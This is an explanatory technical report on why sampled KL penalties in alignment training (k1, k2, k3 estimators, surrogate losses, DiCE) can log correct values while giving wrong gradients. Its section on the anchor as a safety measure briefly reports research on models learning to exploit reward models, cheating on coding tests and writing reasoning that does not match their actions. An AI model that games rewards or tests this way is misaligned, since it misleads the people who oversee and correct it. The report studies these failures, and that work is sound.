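# When a Training Penalty's Logged Value and Its Gradient Disagree: KL Anchors, Entropy Bonuses and Other Constraints in Alignment Training

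## Penalties, gradients and logs in alignment training

Alignment training is the late stage of building a language model, when developers change an already fluent model until it follows instructions and behaves in ways they approve of. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty to the score, typically one that grows as the model moves away from a trusted earlier version of itself, and they plot the size of the penalty during training. But the optimizer changes the model using the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment for every parameter, and the gradient can be wrong even when the plotted value is correct.

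Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, compared two training runs that show the gap between a penalty's logged value and its gradient. Both started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model for mathematics, and used the same set of about 7,300 problems. One run had no penalty. The other penalized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, with a weight of 0.5. Its code estimated the divergence from the model's own answers, using a formula that is correct on average, and logged the result. Over about 200 steps, the two runs were nearly indistinguishable in reward, accuracy, answer length and even distance from the starting model. The weight was large enough to matter, since two other formulas for the same penalty visibly held the reward down at the same weight.

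The formula subtracts an answer's log-probability under the trusted version from its log-probability under the model. The training software differentiated this expression with the sampled answers held fixed. The trusted version never changes, so its term drops out of the derivative. The remaining term pushes down the probability of every sampled answer with equal weight, no matter how likely the answer is under the trusted version. Because probabilities sum to one, these pushes cancel on average and leave only noise.

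### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, π, because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Each training step begins by sampling a batch of answers from π and scoring them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scorer is a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a checker that compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs code against tests.

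The update has a simple shape, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a current textbook, puts at the centre of the subject: multiply "how good was this answer" by "which direction in parameter space makes this answer more likely", and step that way. The direction is the gradient of log π(answer), known as the score function. The measure of goodness is the advantage, meaning the reward minus some baseline such as the average reward. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the score function averages to zero over the policy's own samples. (The same fact emptied the penalty in the run above.)

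Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that popularized RLHF. It usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of answers, and after the first step the current policy differs slightly from the one that wrote them. PPO therefore multiplies each advantage by an importance ratio ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. The gradient for a token is zero if ρ is above a narrow band around 1 (commonly 0.8 to 1.2) and the advantage is positive, or if ρ is below the band and the advantage is negative. PPO also trains another network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come at each token, and uses that prediction as the baseline.

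The DeepSeekMath paper introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping band but drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If three of eight answers are correct, the advantage is about +1.3 for each correct answer and about −0.8 for each wrong one.

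In GRPO, too, the loss value can be uninformative even when training works. On the first step after sampling, ρ equals 1 everywhere and the advantages in each group sum to zero, so the policy part of the loss, averaged answer by answer, is exactly zero. Its gradient is not zero, so the model still learns. Practitioners call an expression written for its gradient rather than its value a surrogate loss.

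### The objective and its penalties

The objective that most of this training aims at is expected reward minus a weighted divergence:

maximize E[R(answer)] − β · KL(π‖ref)

Here ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty against the reward. The divergence is the average of log π(answer) − log ref(answer) over answers drawn from π. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from the answers they have already drawn. Most programs use one of three one-sample estimates, known as k1, k2 and k3. The opening case used k1.

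KL is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(π‖ref), averages over the policy's own answers, while the forward KL, KL(ref‖π), averages over the reference policy's answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and ref gives each a probability of one half. If π shifts to 0.9 and 0.1, the reverse KL is about 0.37 and the forward KL about 0.51. If π gives the second answer zero probability, the reverse KL rises only to about 0.69, while the forward KL becomes infinite. A policy can therefore stop producing half of what the reference policy would have said while its reverse KL stays modest.

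Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, call KL(ref‖π) the "reverse" KL, whereas Liu and colleagues, Lambert and most recent work on language models use that name for KL(π‖ref). This report follows the majority usage throughout, even when discussing sources that use the opposite convention.

Developers reward variety with an entropy bonus, which adds a small multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. Entropy is the average of −log π(answer) over the policy's answers. It is high when the policy spreads its probability widely and low when it repeats itself. Reverse KL equals minus the entropy of π, minus the average log-probability that ref assigns to π's answers, so a reverse KL penalty of weight β already includes an entropy bonus of weight β.

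An auxiliary penalty is any other term that keeps low a quantity the main reward does not measure, such as a classifier's estimate of harm. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute used one in coding runs where passing the tests earned 4 points. They subtracted 0.5 points whenever a judging model found that the policy's written reasoning did not match what it then did.

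### Automatic differentiation and the two places for a penalty

Libraries such as PyTorch compute these gradients by automatic differentiation. They record the arithmetic that leads from the parameters to the loss, then apply the chain rule backwards through the record. In ordinary supervised training the record is complete, because the examples come from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning the examples come from the policy, so changing the parameters alters which answers it draws. The record omits this dependence because, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) points out, automatic differentiation cannot pass back through the sampling step. The loss receives each answer as a list of token numbers with no derivative attached.

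Programmers can also deliberately cut the record of operations used to compute gradients. A stop-gradient, called `detach` in PyTorch, makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. The quantity's value doesn't change, so the dashboard looks the same.

With these tools a penalty can go in either of two places. Write `logp` for log π(answer) and `logp_ref` for log ref(answer), one number per sampled answer. With the penalty in the reward, simplified code reads:

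```
kl   = (logp - logp_ref).detach()
adv  = normalize(reward - beta * kl)
loss = -(adv * logp).mean()
```

With the penalty in the loss:

```
kl   = kl_estimate(logp, logp_ref)
adv  = normalize(reward)
loss = -(adv * logp).mean() + beta * kl.mean()
```

When the KL estimate is in the reward, it is a fixed deduction from an answer's score. An answer loses points if π gives it a much higher probability than ref does, and the ordinary update then makes that answer less likely. When the estimate is in the loss, the optimizer follows the derivative of the formula in `kl_estimate`. Both programs log the same `kl.mean()` if they use the same estimate on the same answers.

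PPO for language models traditionally puts k1 in the reward, and GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues write the true gradient as the sum of two terms. The first comes from the change in which answers the policy samples, and the second from the change in the value computed on each answer. A penalty in the reward supplies the first term, and a penalty in the loss supplies the second. For k1 the second term averages to zero, so on average k1 gives the whole gradient in the reward and none of it in the loss.

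The two placements also differ in scale. Liu and colleagues note that implementations that deduct the KL penalty from the reward normalize the two together, while those that add the penalty separately normalize only the reward and leave the penalty at full size. Penalties with the same β, such as 0.05, may therefore differ in strength between the two, even where both gradients point in the correct direction.

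### Why the anchor counts as a safety measure

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and optimizing hard against it produces bad answers that score well. The symptoms Lambert lists are repeated text, abrupt switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in an extremely wrong answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says RLHF typically includes a KL penalty because the policy can exploit errors in the reward model in this way. The penalty helps because the reward model was trained on answers written by an early version of the policy. Staying close to that version keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are accurate, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, though it also limits how much the policy can learn.

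Learning to exploit the reward can lead a model to misbehave outside the training task. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tests also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicates the effect in an open training environment.

The anchor is also meant to protect behaviour that developers have already vetted. A reward for correct mathematics does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests or retains its earlier skills. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the amount a model forgot, across several kinds of training, tracked its KL divergence from the starting model with an R² of 0.96. That result uses the forward divergence, KL(ref‖π), whereas the usual penalty targets the reverse.

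The anchor's strength depends on β. A policy that maximizes the objective perfectly gives each answer a probability proportional to ref(answer) · exp(R/β). One extra point of reward then multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.02. With a small β, the anchor can slow the policy's move toward a rewarded exploit, but it can hardly rule out the exploit at the optimum unless ref gives the exploit almost no probability.

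Experiments with small penalty weights are consistent with this. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming problems with known loopholes, told the models not to use the loopholes, and set the penalty weight β to 0, 0.005 or 0.02. All four models learned to cheat under most of these settings. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the average misalignment score after training was 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% at the highest weight. The penalty in these runs was part of the loss, as in GRPO, so the results are evidence about that implementation and not about a correctly differentiated reverse KL.

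Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. Starting from the same formula for the optimal policy, they prove that its rate of safe answers equals the reference policy's whenever task success and safety are statistically independent. Without independence, they give a worst-case bound on the change in that rate, equal to the square root of the chi-square divergence between the two policies. This bound is weak. For a model that initially solves a tenth of its problems, with β = 0.5, it is about 1.2, but a rate between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. The theoretical case for safety therefore rests mostly on the independence assumption. On five sets of harmful prompts, they found that models trained with verifiable rewards kept their guardrails, but the ablations they describe vary only the algorithm, model size and task domain, so the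 KL term's contribution is unknown. The theorems also concern the optimum of the stated objective, so they don't cover a run whose penalty has the gradient of a different quantity or a gradient that averages to zero.

Even a correctly implemented anchor has drawbacks. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a flawed reward can move the policy but doesn't repair the reward. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and cancelled a reduction in reward hacking that training would otherwise have produced. Golechha and colleagues found in their June work that a KL penalty can make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of what it does.

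KL to a reference policy remains the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert, although many recipes for reasoning models now omit it. Golechha and colleagues report that most open frontier pipelines, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, use a reverse-KL-style term. Proprietary laboratories have not said publicly whether theirs do.

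## Why a sampled penalty can report the right value and give the wrong gradient

By the product rule, the gradient of a KL penalty has two parts, and automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate computes only one of them. When the estimate is k1, the missing part is the whole gradient.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let f(y) be any quantity that the program computes for an answer y, such as a reward or a KL estimate. Its average under the policy is a sum over all possible answers, with each answer weighted by its probability:

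E[f] = Σ π(y) · f(y)

Both factors can depend on the parameters. With ∇ for the derivative with respect to the parameters, the product rule gives

∇E[f] = Σ f(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇f(y)

No program can sum over every possible answer. But ∇π equals π · ∇log π, and this identity turns the sum containing ∇π into another average over the policy's own answers:

∇E[f] = E[f · ∇log π] + E[∇f]

The score-function term, E[f · ∇log π], accounts for the change in what the policy writes, and the pathwise term, E[∇f], accounts for the change in the number computed for each answer. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula for the general case, in which the parameters appear both in the sampling distribution and inside the average.

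Training code replaces E[f] with the mean of f over a batch. Differentiating that mean gives the mean of ∇f, which estimates only the path-wise part of the gradient of E[f]. The batch mean can therefore be value-unbiased (its value is correct on average) without being gradient-unbiased (its gradient is correct on average).

This mistake is unlikely with a reward. Once the answer is fixed, a reward doesn't depend on the parameters, so its path-wise part is zero and its gradient consists entirely of the score-function part. A programmer who asked PyTorch to differentiate a bare reward would get an error. A KL estimate contains log π, which does depend on the parameters, so PyTorch differentiates it without an error and returns plausible numbers. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) observes that people often ignore the path-wise part, because in many problems f doesn't depend on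 the parameters. Code that differentiates a sampled KL estimate omits the score-function part instead.

For k1, what remains after this omission is zero on average. With ref frozen, ∇f is just the score function, ∇log π, and its average is

E[∇log π] = Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The true gradient of the reverse KL is thus the score-function part alone:

∇KL(π‖ref) = E[(log π − log ref) · ∇log π]

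Liu and colleagues rewrite any KL loss as a coefficient multiplying the score function. The coefficient sets how strongly the update lowers each answer's probability. In the true gradient, it is the log-ratio, log π − log ref, which is large when an answer is much more likely under π than under ref, and negative when it is less likely. When the code differentiates k1 instead, the coefficient is 1 for every answer.

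### An example with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The policy gives them probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives each 0.5. The policy's only parameter is the logit, the logarithm of the odds of A against B. The score function is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| Quantity | Answer A | Answer B | Average under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under π | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
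| Probability under ref | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Log-ratio, log π − log ref (k1) | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| Score function (the derivative of k1) | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Log-ratio × score function | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |

The KL divergence is 0.193 and its true gradient is 0.222. As a check, raising the logit by 0.1 raises the divergence from 0.193 to 0.215, which is consistent with that gradient. Gradient descent using the true gradient would lower the logit and move the policy back towards even odds, but using the derivative of k1 would, on average, leave the policy unchanged.

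Individual batches can still produce nonzero gradients. In a batch of ten answers with eight As and two Bs, the logged KL equals the true value, 0.193, and the derivative of k1 is zero. With nine As the derivative is +0.1, and descent lowers the logit. With seven As it is −0.1, and descent raises the logit, taking the policy further from ref. In every batch the derivative equals the share of As minus 0.8, so it reflects only sampling noise.

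The reference policy does not affect this number. If ref gave A a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5, the KL would be 0.429 and the true gradient −0.513, so a correct penalty would raise A's probability rather than lower it. But the derivative of k1 would be the same as before in every batch. The value logged on the dashboard would still reflect the new reference policy correctly, because the value of k1 contains log ref.

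Larger batches make the logged value more accurate but don't correct the gradient. The noise in the derivative falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, so the derivative converges to zero. Tang and Munos compared both gradient estimates with the exact gradient in a simulated problem with 100 possible answers. As they added samples, the error of the score-function estimate kept falling, while the error from differentiating k1 levelled off at a high value.

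### Stochastic computation graphs and surrogate losses

A language model makes a random choice at every token, and each choice affects the ones after it. Schulman and colleagues extended the two-part formula to programs of this kind. They represent a program as a stochastic computation graph, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities that depend on it. The graph has three types of node:

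- Input nodes hold values that come from outside, including the parameters.
- Deterministic nodes are functions of the nodes that feed into them.
- Stochastic nodes are random draws, with a distribution that depends on the nodes that feed into them.

Some of the deterministic nodes are costs, and the goal is to reduce their expected sum. In alignment training, the sampled tokens are stochastic nodes, and the costs are the negative reward and the KL penalty. The parameters influence the reward only through the tokens, but they influence the penalty both through the tokens and directly through log π.

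The gradient theorem in Schulman and colleagues counts both kinds of route:

∇E[total cost] = E[ Σ ∇log p(w) · Q(w) + Σ ∇c ]

Here w runs over the random draws whose distributions depend on the parameters along a path with no other random draw. Q(w) is the sum of the sampled costs that w influences. The last sum runs over the costs c that depend on the parameters along a path with no random draw. For a language model, the theorem multiplies each token's score function by the sum of the penalties on that token and all later ones, since each token affects the ones after it. The functions need derivatives only along paths with no random draw, so a reward can come from a program that runs unit tests.

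Corollary 1 of the same paper turns the theorem into something a programmer can use. It defines a surrogate loss,

L = Σ log p(w) · Q(w) + Σ c

in which the program treats every Q(w) as a constant. Ordinary automatic differentiation of L gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

In the two-answer example, the surrogate L for the KL penalty is log π(y) times a frozen copy of k1, plus k1 itself. Its gradient averages 0.222, which is correct, but its value averages 0.404, which is neither the divergence nor any other quantity of interest. Dropping the last k1, whose derivative averages to zero, leaves the average gradient at 0.222 but changes the average value to 0.211. The value is informative in one special case, when all costs are negative and none depends directly on the parameters. Schulman and colleagues prove that L is then an upper bound on the true objective, up to a constant. A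 KL penalty depends directly on the parameters, so the result doesn't apply to it.

The policy part of GRPO's loss is also a surrogate, and it is zero on the first step after sampling. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in the open training library TRL, defines it as minus the advantage times π/[π], where the brackets mark a copy of π that the software treats as constant. Suppose a batch contains one A and one B from the example, and that A was correct and B wrong, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Both ratios equal 1, so the loss is −½ · (1 − 1) = 0. The derivative of each ratio is the score function, so the gradient is −½ · (0.2 + 0.8) = −0.5, and descent raises the probability of A.

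This behaviour has confused people who train models. In May 2025 a user posted a log in the Hugging Face forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* and asked whether the model had been trained at all. The loss was 0.0 at all 48 logged steps, while the size of the gradient stayed between about 0.07 and 0.12. A reply said the model was being trained, and the log supports this. The run's average loss, reported at the end with more digits, was 0.0000217, and the logged KL averaged 0.00054. The loss is 0.04 times the KL, as one would expect if β was 0.04 and the policy part contributed nothing to the value. The logged loss was a small KL penalty and did not show the part of the loss that trained the model to earn rewards.

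### Multiplying by a ratio that equals one

The ratio π/[π] also repairs a KL penalty. Its value is 1 for every sampled answer, so multiplying by it leaves the logged number alone. Its derivative is ∇π/π, which is the score function. When the code differentiates the product of the ratio and a KL estimate f, the product rule yields

∇(ratio · f) = f · ∇log π + ∇f

These are the two parts of the true gradient. In code, with `logp` for the log-probability of a whole answer:

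```
ratio = (logp - logp.detach()).exp()
kl    = ratio * (logp - logp_ref)
loss  = policy_loss + beta * kl.mean()
```

In the two-answer example, the derivative is now 0.2 · (0.470 + 1) = 0.294 for A and −0.8 · (−0.916 + 1) = −0.067 for B. Their average under the policy is 0.222, and `kl.mean()` still averages 0.193. Both the logged value and the gradient are correct. Replacing `ratio` with 1 to simplify the code would leave the logged value unchanged but remove the penalty's effect.

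The device works because automatic differentiation can return something other than the derivative of the value a program computes. The value of `ratio` is constant, so its derivative is zero, yet the software returns the score function. *Storchastic* (van Krieken, Tomczak and ten Teije, 2021) makes this precise by defining a separate operation for evaluating an expression. If the expression contains a stop-gradient, differentiating before evaluating can give a different result from differentiating after. Nobody can detect this difference from the values alone.

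Developers of Open Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, discussed this problem publicly in January 2025. In *GRPO implementation update*, vwxyzjn (2025) had added a KL penalty to the loss and found that the divergence was higher than in an earlier run with a faulty penalty. gauravpandeyamu suspected k1, because a decent estimate of the divergence can have the wrong gradient, and proposed multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the policy that wrote the answers. On the first update after sampling, this ratio is π/[π], which equals 1. A comparison of four penalties confirmed the suspicion. With plain k1, a larger β went with a larger KL. A gradient that averages to zero could well cause this, because β then scales only the noise. With the ratio in place, the divergence looked acceptable. The ratio's purpose is easy to miss when its value is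 1, and vwxyzjn still asked why it was there, adding "I don't get it".

### DiCE and Storchastic

Surrogate losses work for ordinary training, which uses only first derivatives. They fail for methods that differentiate twice, such as those that train a model to learn quickly by differentiating through its learning steps. Treating Q(w) as a constant makes the first derivative correct but removes the dependence on the parameters that the second derivative requires.

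Foerster and colleagues demonstrate the failure with a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The objective is 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails, so its average is 1 + θ − 2θ², with first derivative 1 − 4θ and second derivative −4. Applying the surrogate recipe twice gives the correct first derivative but a second derivative of −2. Newton's method chooses its step by dividing the first derivative by the second, and with the correct derivatives it would reach the optimum, θ = 0.25, in one step. With −2, its steps are twice as long, so starting from θ = 0.5 it alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever. The same error arises whenever an objective contains a regularization term that depends on both the parameters and the samples. Their practical example is an entropy bonus, and a KL penalty has the same structure.

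The proposed remedy, DiCE, generalizes the ratio from the previous section. For each cost, the MagicBox operator adds up the log-probabilities of all the random draws that influenced the cost, subtracts a frozen copy of the sum, and takes the exponential, so its value is always 1. The DiCE objective multiplies each cost by its own MagicBox and, unlike a surrogate loss, does not freeze the cost. For a penalty on the tenth token of an answer, the operator would cover the first ten tokens, so the gradient would include the effect of the earlier choices on the later penalty.

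DiCE guarantees that its estimates of the objective and its derivatives of every order are correct on average, so the logged value of a DiCE loss is a valid estimate of the objective. Foerster and colleagues checked the derivatives on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated two-player game whose exact derivatives they could calculate. With 100,000 samples, the estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the true first derivatives and 0.97 with the true second derivatives. By 2018, the probabilistic programming libraries Pyro and TensorFlow Probability used the method.

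An estimate that is correct on average can still be noisy, and DiCE alone does little to reduce the noise. Foerster and colleagues add a baseline b through the term (1 − MagicBox) · b, which has value zero but steadies the gradient, and they found it essential for accurate estimates. Storchastic, a PyTorch library, lets the programmer choose a different gradient estimator at each sampling step. Van Krieken and colleagues describe every estimator by four components: how it draws samples, how it weights them, which function provides the gradient, and what it subtracts to reduce noise. They prove that the whole program's derivatives are unbiased if each estimator separately meets certain conditions. The main conditions are that, at every order of differentiation from zero (the value itself) up to the one required, the estimator's local surrogate has the right average and the subtracted term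 averages to zero. Some estimators meet the conditions only for first derivatives.

These guarantees hold only for losses built with the systems' own operators. They do not cover a hand-written line that averages k1 over a batch and adds it to the loss, and van Krieken and colleagues remark that programmers often implement the surrogate approach incorrectly. Even when the guarantees hold, both systems compute the correct derivative of the objective as written, without checking that it is the one the programmer intended.

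### When value and gradient agree

Differentiating a sample average directly gives the right gradient whenever the program tracks every way the parameters affect the average. In supervised learning the dataset is fixed, so the score-function part is zero and the path-wise part is the whole gradient. The same is true of a forward KL penalty estimated on answers that the reference policy wrote in advance, so a program can differentiate that estimate directly. Answers from an earlier version of the policy are also fixed, but averaging the penalty over them estimates its mean under that earlier version, not the reverse KL of the current policy.

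An exact sum over all outcomes works too. If the code for the two-answer example computes

0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5)

with both probabilities as live functions of the logit, the record includes the weights 0.8 and 0.2 as well as the logarithms, and automatic differentiation returns 0.222. (Detaching the weights would bring back the zero.) For a language model the sum is possible at a single token, where the outcomes are the entries of the vocabulary. It isn't possible for whole answers, whose number grows exponentially with length. Tang and Munos also caution that adding up exact sums token by token leaves out the effect of each token on the penalties that come later.

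When outcomes are continuous, a program can often use reparameterization, which computes each sample as a differentiable function of the parameters and separate random noise. Suppose π is a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and ref is the same distribution with mean 0. The KL divergence is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. At a sampled point x, the log-ratio k1 is θx − θ²/2. If the program treats x as fixed, the derivative is x − θ, which averages to zero, just as it does for text. If the program instead draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and computes x = θ + ε, the log-ratio becomes θ²/2 + θε. Its derivative is θ + ε, which averages to θ, the correct gradient. Both programs use the same formula for k1, but only the second includes x's dependence on θ in the derivative. PyTorch offers the two options as `sample` and `rsample`, which draw from the same distribution.

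Reparameterization usually gives less noisy gradients than the score function, and it is the standard way to train variational autoencoders, which are generative models with continuous hidden variables. It requires the loss to change continuously with the parameters once the noise is fixed. Sampled tokens don't meet this requirement, because a small shift in the parameters either leaves a token unchanged or abruptly switches it to a different one. Van Krieken and colleagues note that applying the method to discrete choices introduces bias. A program that estimates the reverse KL from sampled text therefore needs a score-function term to get an unbiased gradient. That term can come from the reward, a surrogate loss, a ratio equal to 1, or an estimate whose own derivative happens to supply it.

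## What each form of KL penalty pushes the model toward

Of the three common estimates of reverse KL, k2 is the only one whose derivative is right on average and also the only one whose value is wrong on average. This happened because the estimates were first used to measure KL, and training code later used them as losses.

### How the estimates rank as measurements

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, considered a programmer who can compute the probability of any sample under two distributions but cannot sum over all outcomes. In reinforcement learning the divergence is often just a diagnostic, so the aim was a number with little error. For samples from π, and with r = ref/π, the three candidates are

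k1 = −log r

k2 = ½(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the quantity that the definition of KL averages. It is right on average but noisy, because it is often negative while the divergence never is. k2 is never negative. Its average isn't the KL divergence, but the two agree to second order when the distributions are close. k3 is k1 plus the term r − 1, which averages exactly zero under π because Σ π · (ref/π) = Σ ref = 1. Statisticians call such an addition a control variate: it leaves the average alone and can cancel noise. Since log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 is never negative either.

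Schulman compared the three estimators on ten million samples from pairs of normal distributions. The table gives the bias and the standard deviation of a single estimate, each divided by the true KL.

| Estimate | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Spread, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Spread, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

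At the smaller divergence, k1 takes about 40,000 samples to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the true value, while k3 takes about 200. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

That ranking depends on the two distributions being fairly close. Liu and colleagues point out that k3 contains r, which has no upper limit, so the variance of k3 can be very large or even infinite when the policy almost never produces an output that the reference policy still produces. In the two-answer example, if π gives A a probability of 0.99 and ref gives it 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.64. The standard deviation is about 0.46 for k1 and about 4.5 for k3.

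The note ranks the estimates only by bias and variance, and neither determines an estimate's gradient. The GRPO paper nevertheless cited the note when it put k3 in the loss on the grounds that k3 is unbiased.

### The average gradient of each form

Every form of the penalty multiplies the score function, ∇log π, by a coefficient. That coefficient is the estimate itself when the penalty is in the reward, and a factor from the estimate's derivative when it is in the loss. The derivatives below all follow from ∇log r = −∇log π and ∇r = −r · ∇log π.

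**k1.** As the previous section showed, using k1 in the reward makes the coefficient the log-ratio, which gives the reverse-KL gradient. Using it in the loss makes the coefficient 1, which gives a gradient of zero on average.

**k2 in loss.** The penalty is ½u², where u is log π − log ref. Its gradient is u · ∇u, and ∇u is ∇log π, so the coefficient on ∇log π is again the log-ratio. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in loss and k1 in reward have the same average gradient when the samples come from the current policy. The penalty's contribution is also identical on each sample.

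k2 gets the right gradient through a fortunate omission. Differentiating a batch mean of k2 leaves out the score-function part of the gradient of E[k2], and what remains happens to be the gradient of the reverse KL. If a programmer multiplied k2 by the ratio π/[π] from the previous section, the code would correctly minimise E[k2], which isn't the divergence anyone wanted.

**k3 in loss.** The coefficient is 1 − r. The 1 averages to zero, as it does for k1, which leaves

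E[(1 − r) · ∇log π] = −Σ π · (ref/π) · ∇log π = −Σ ref · ∇log π = ∇KL(ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL. The last step holds because KL(ref‖π) depends on the parameters only through −Σ ref · log π.

The average gradient of k3 therefore comes entirely from the control variate, which was added only to reduce noise. Tang and Munos show this by giving the control variate a weight λ. The estimate k1 + λ(r − 1) has the right average for any λ, but its derivative averages λ times the forward-KL gradient. Setting λ to 0 gives k1, whose average gradient is zero, and setting it to 1 gives k3. If λ were −1, the logged KL would still be correct on average, but gradient descent would drive the policy away from the reference.

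**k3 in reward.** The coefficient is k3 itself, which is k1 plus r − 1. By the same steps,

E[k3 · ∇log π] = E[k1 · ∇log π] + E[r · ∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖ref) − ∇KL(ref‖π)

The forward KL enters with a minus sign, so the penalty rewards the policy for increasing it.

The table applies the five forms to the earlier example, where π gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and ref gives each 0.5. A positive gradient means descent lowers the odds of A, which moves π back towards the reference.

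| Form | Average value | Value right? | Average gradient | Gradient right? | What the updates minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | 0.193 | Yes | 0.222 | Yes | Reverse KL |
| k1 in loss | 0.193 | Yes | 0 | No | Nothing |
| k2 in loss | 0.172 | No | 0.222 | Yes | Reverse KL |
| k3 in loss | 0.193 | Yes | 0.300 | No | Forward KL |
| k3 in reward | 0.193 | Yes | −0.078 | No | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

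Four of the five forms have the same average logged value, but their gradients range from a pull that is too strong, through zero, to a push in the wrong direction. The fifth form has a biased logged value but a correct gradient.

### What happens to a single sampled answer

The averages don't show how differently the forms treat individual answers. The next table gives each form's coefficient for an answer, depending on how much more or less likely the answer is under the policy than under the reference.

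| π/ref | k1 in reward or k2 in loss: log(π/ref) | k3 in loss: 1 − ref/π | k3 in reward: k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.62 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.111 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −9 | 6.70 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 | 94.4 |

Near the reference, the coefficient from using k3 in the loss, 1 − ref/π, is a good substitute for the correct one, log(π/ref). Liu and colleagues describe it as a first-order approximation, and the two differ by only about 5% when π deviates from the reference by 10%. The gap widens as π moves further above or below the reference.

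When the policy makes an answer much more likely than the reference does, the k3-in-loss coefficient levels off at 1. It is hardly larger when the answer is a million times more likely than when it is a hundred times more likely, whereas the correct coefficient keeps rising and reaches 13.8 at a million times. When the policy makes an answer much less likely than the reference does, the k3-in-loss coefficient explodes.

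Suppose π has moved to 0.99 for A and 0.01 for B. The average gradient of k3 in loss is now 0.490, and about 99% of it comes from B, which appears about once in 100 samples. A batch of 100 answers contains no B 37% of the time, and the gradient from such a batch is only 0.005. When B does appear, each occurrence contributes a derivative of 48.5 before averaging. With k2 in loss, B still supplies about 85% of the average gradient, but each occurrence contributes a derivative of only 3.9. Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the k3-in-loss coefficient equals the chi-square divergence of ref from π. In this example, that divergence is 0.56 at the original probabilities and 24 at the new ones.

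### The policy that each penalty favours

The two KL directions also lead to different policies once a reward is present. With reverse KL, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to ref · exp(R/β), as the first section explained. Tang and Munos give the corresponding optimum for forward KL:

π(y) = β · ref(y) / (c − R(y))

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In a simulated problem with 100 answers, they found that a policy trained with k3 in loss converged to this second optimum rather than the first.

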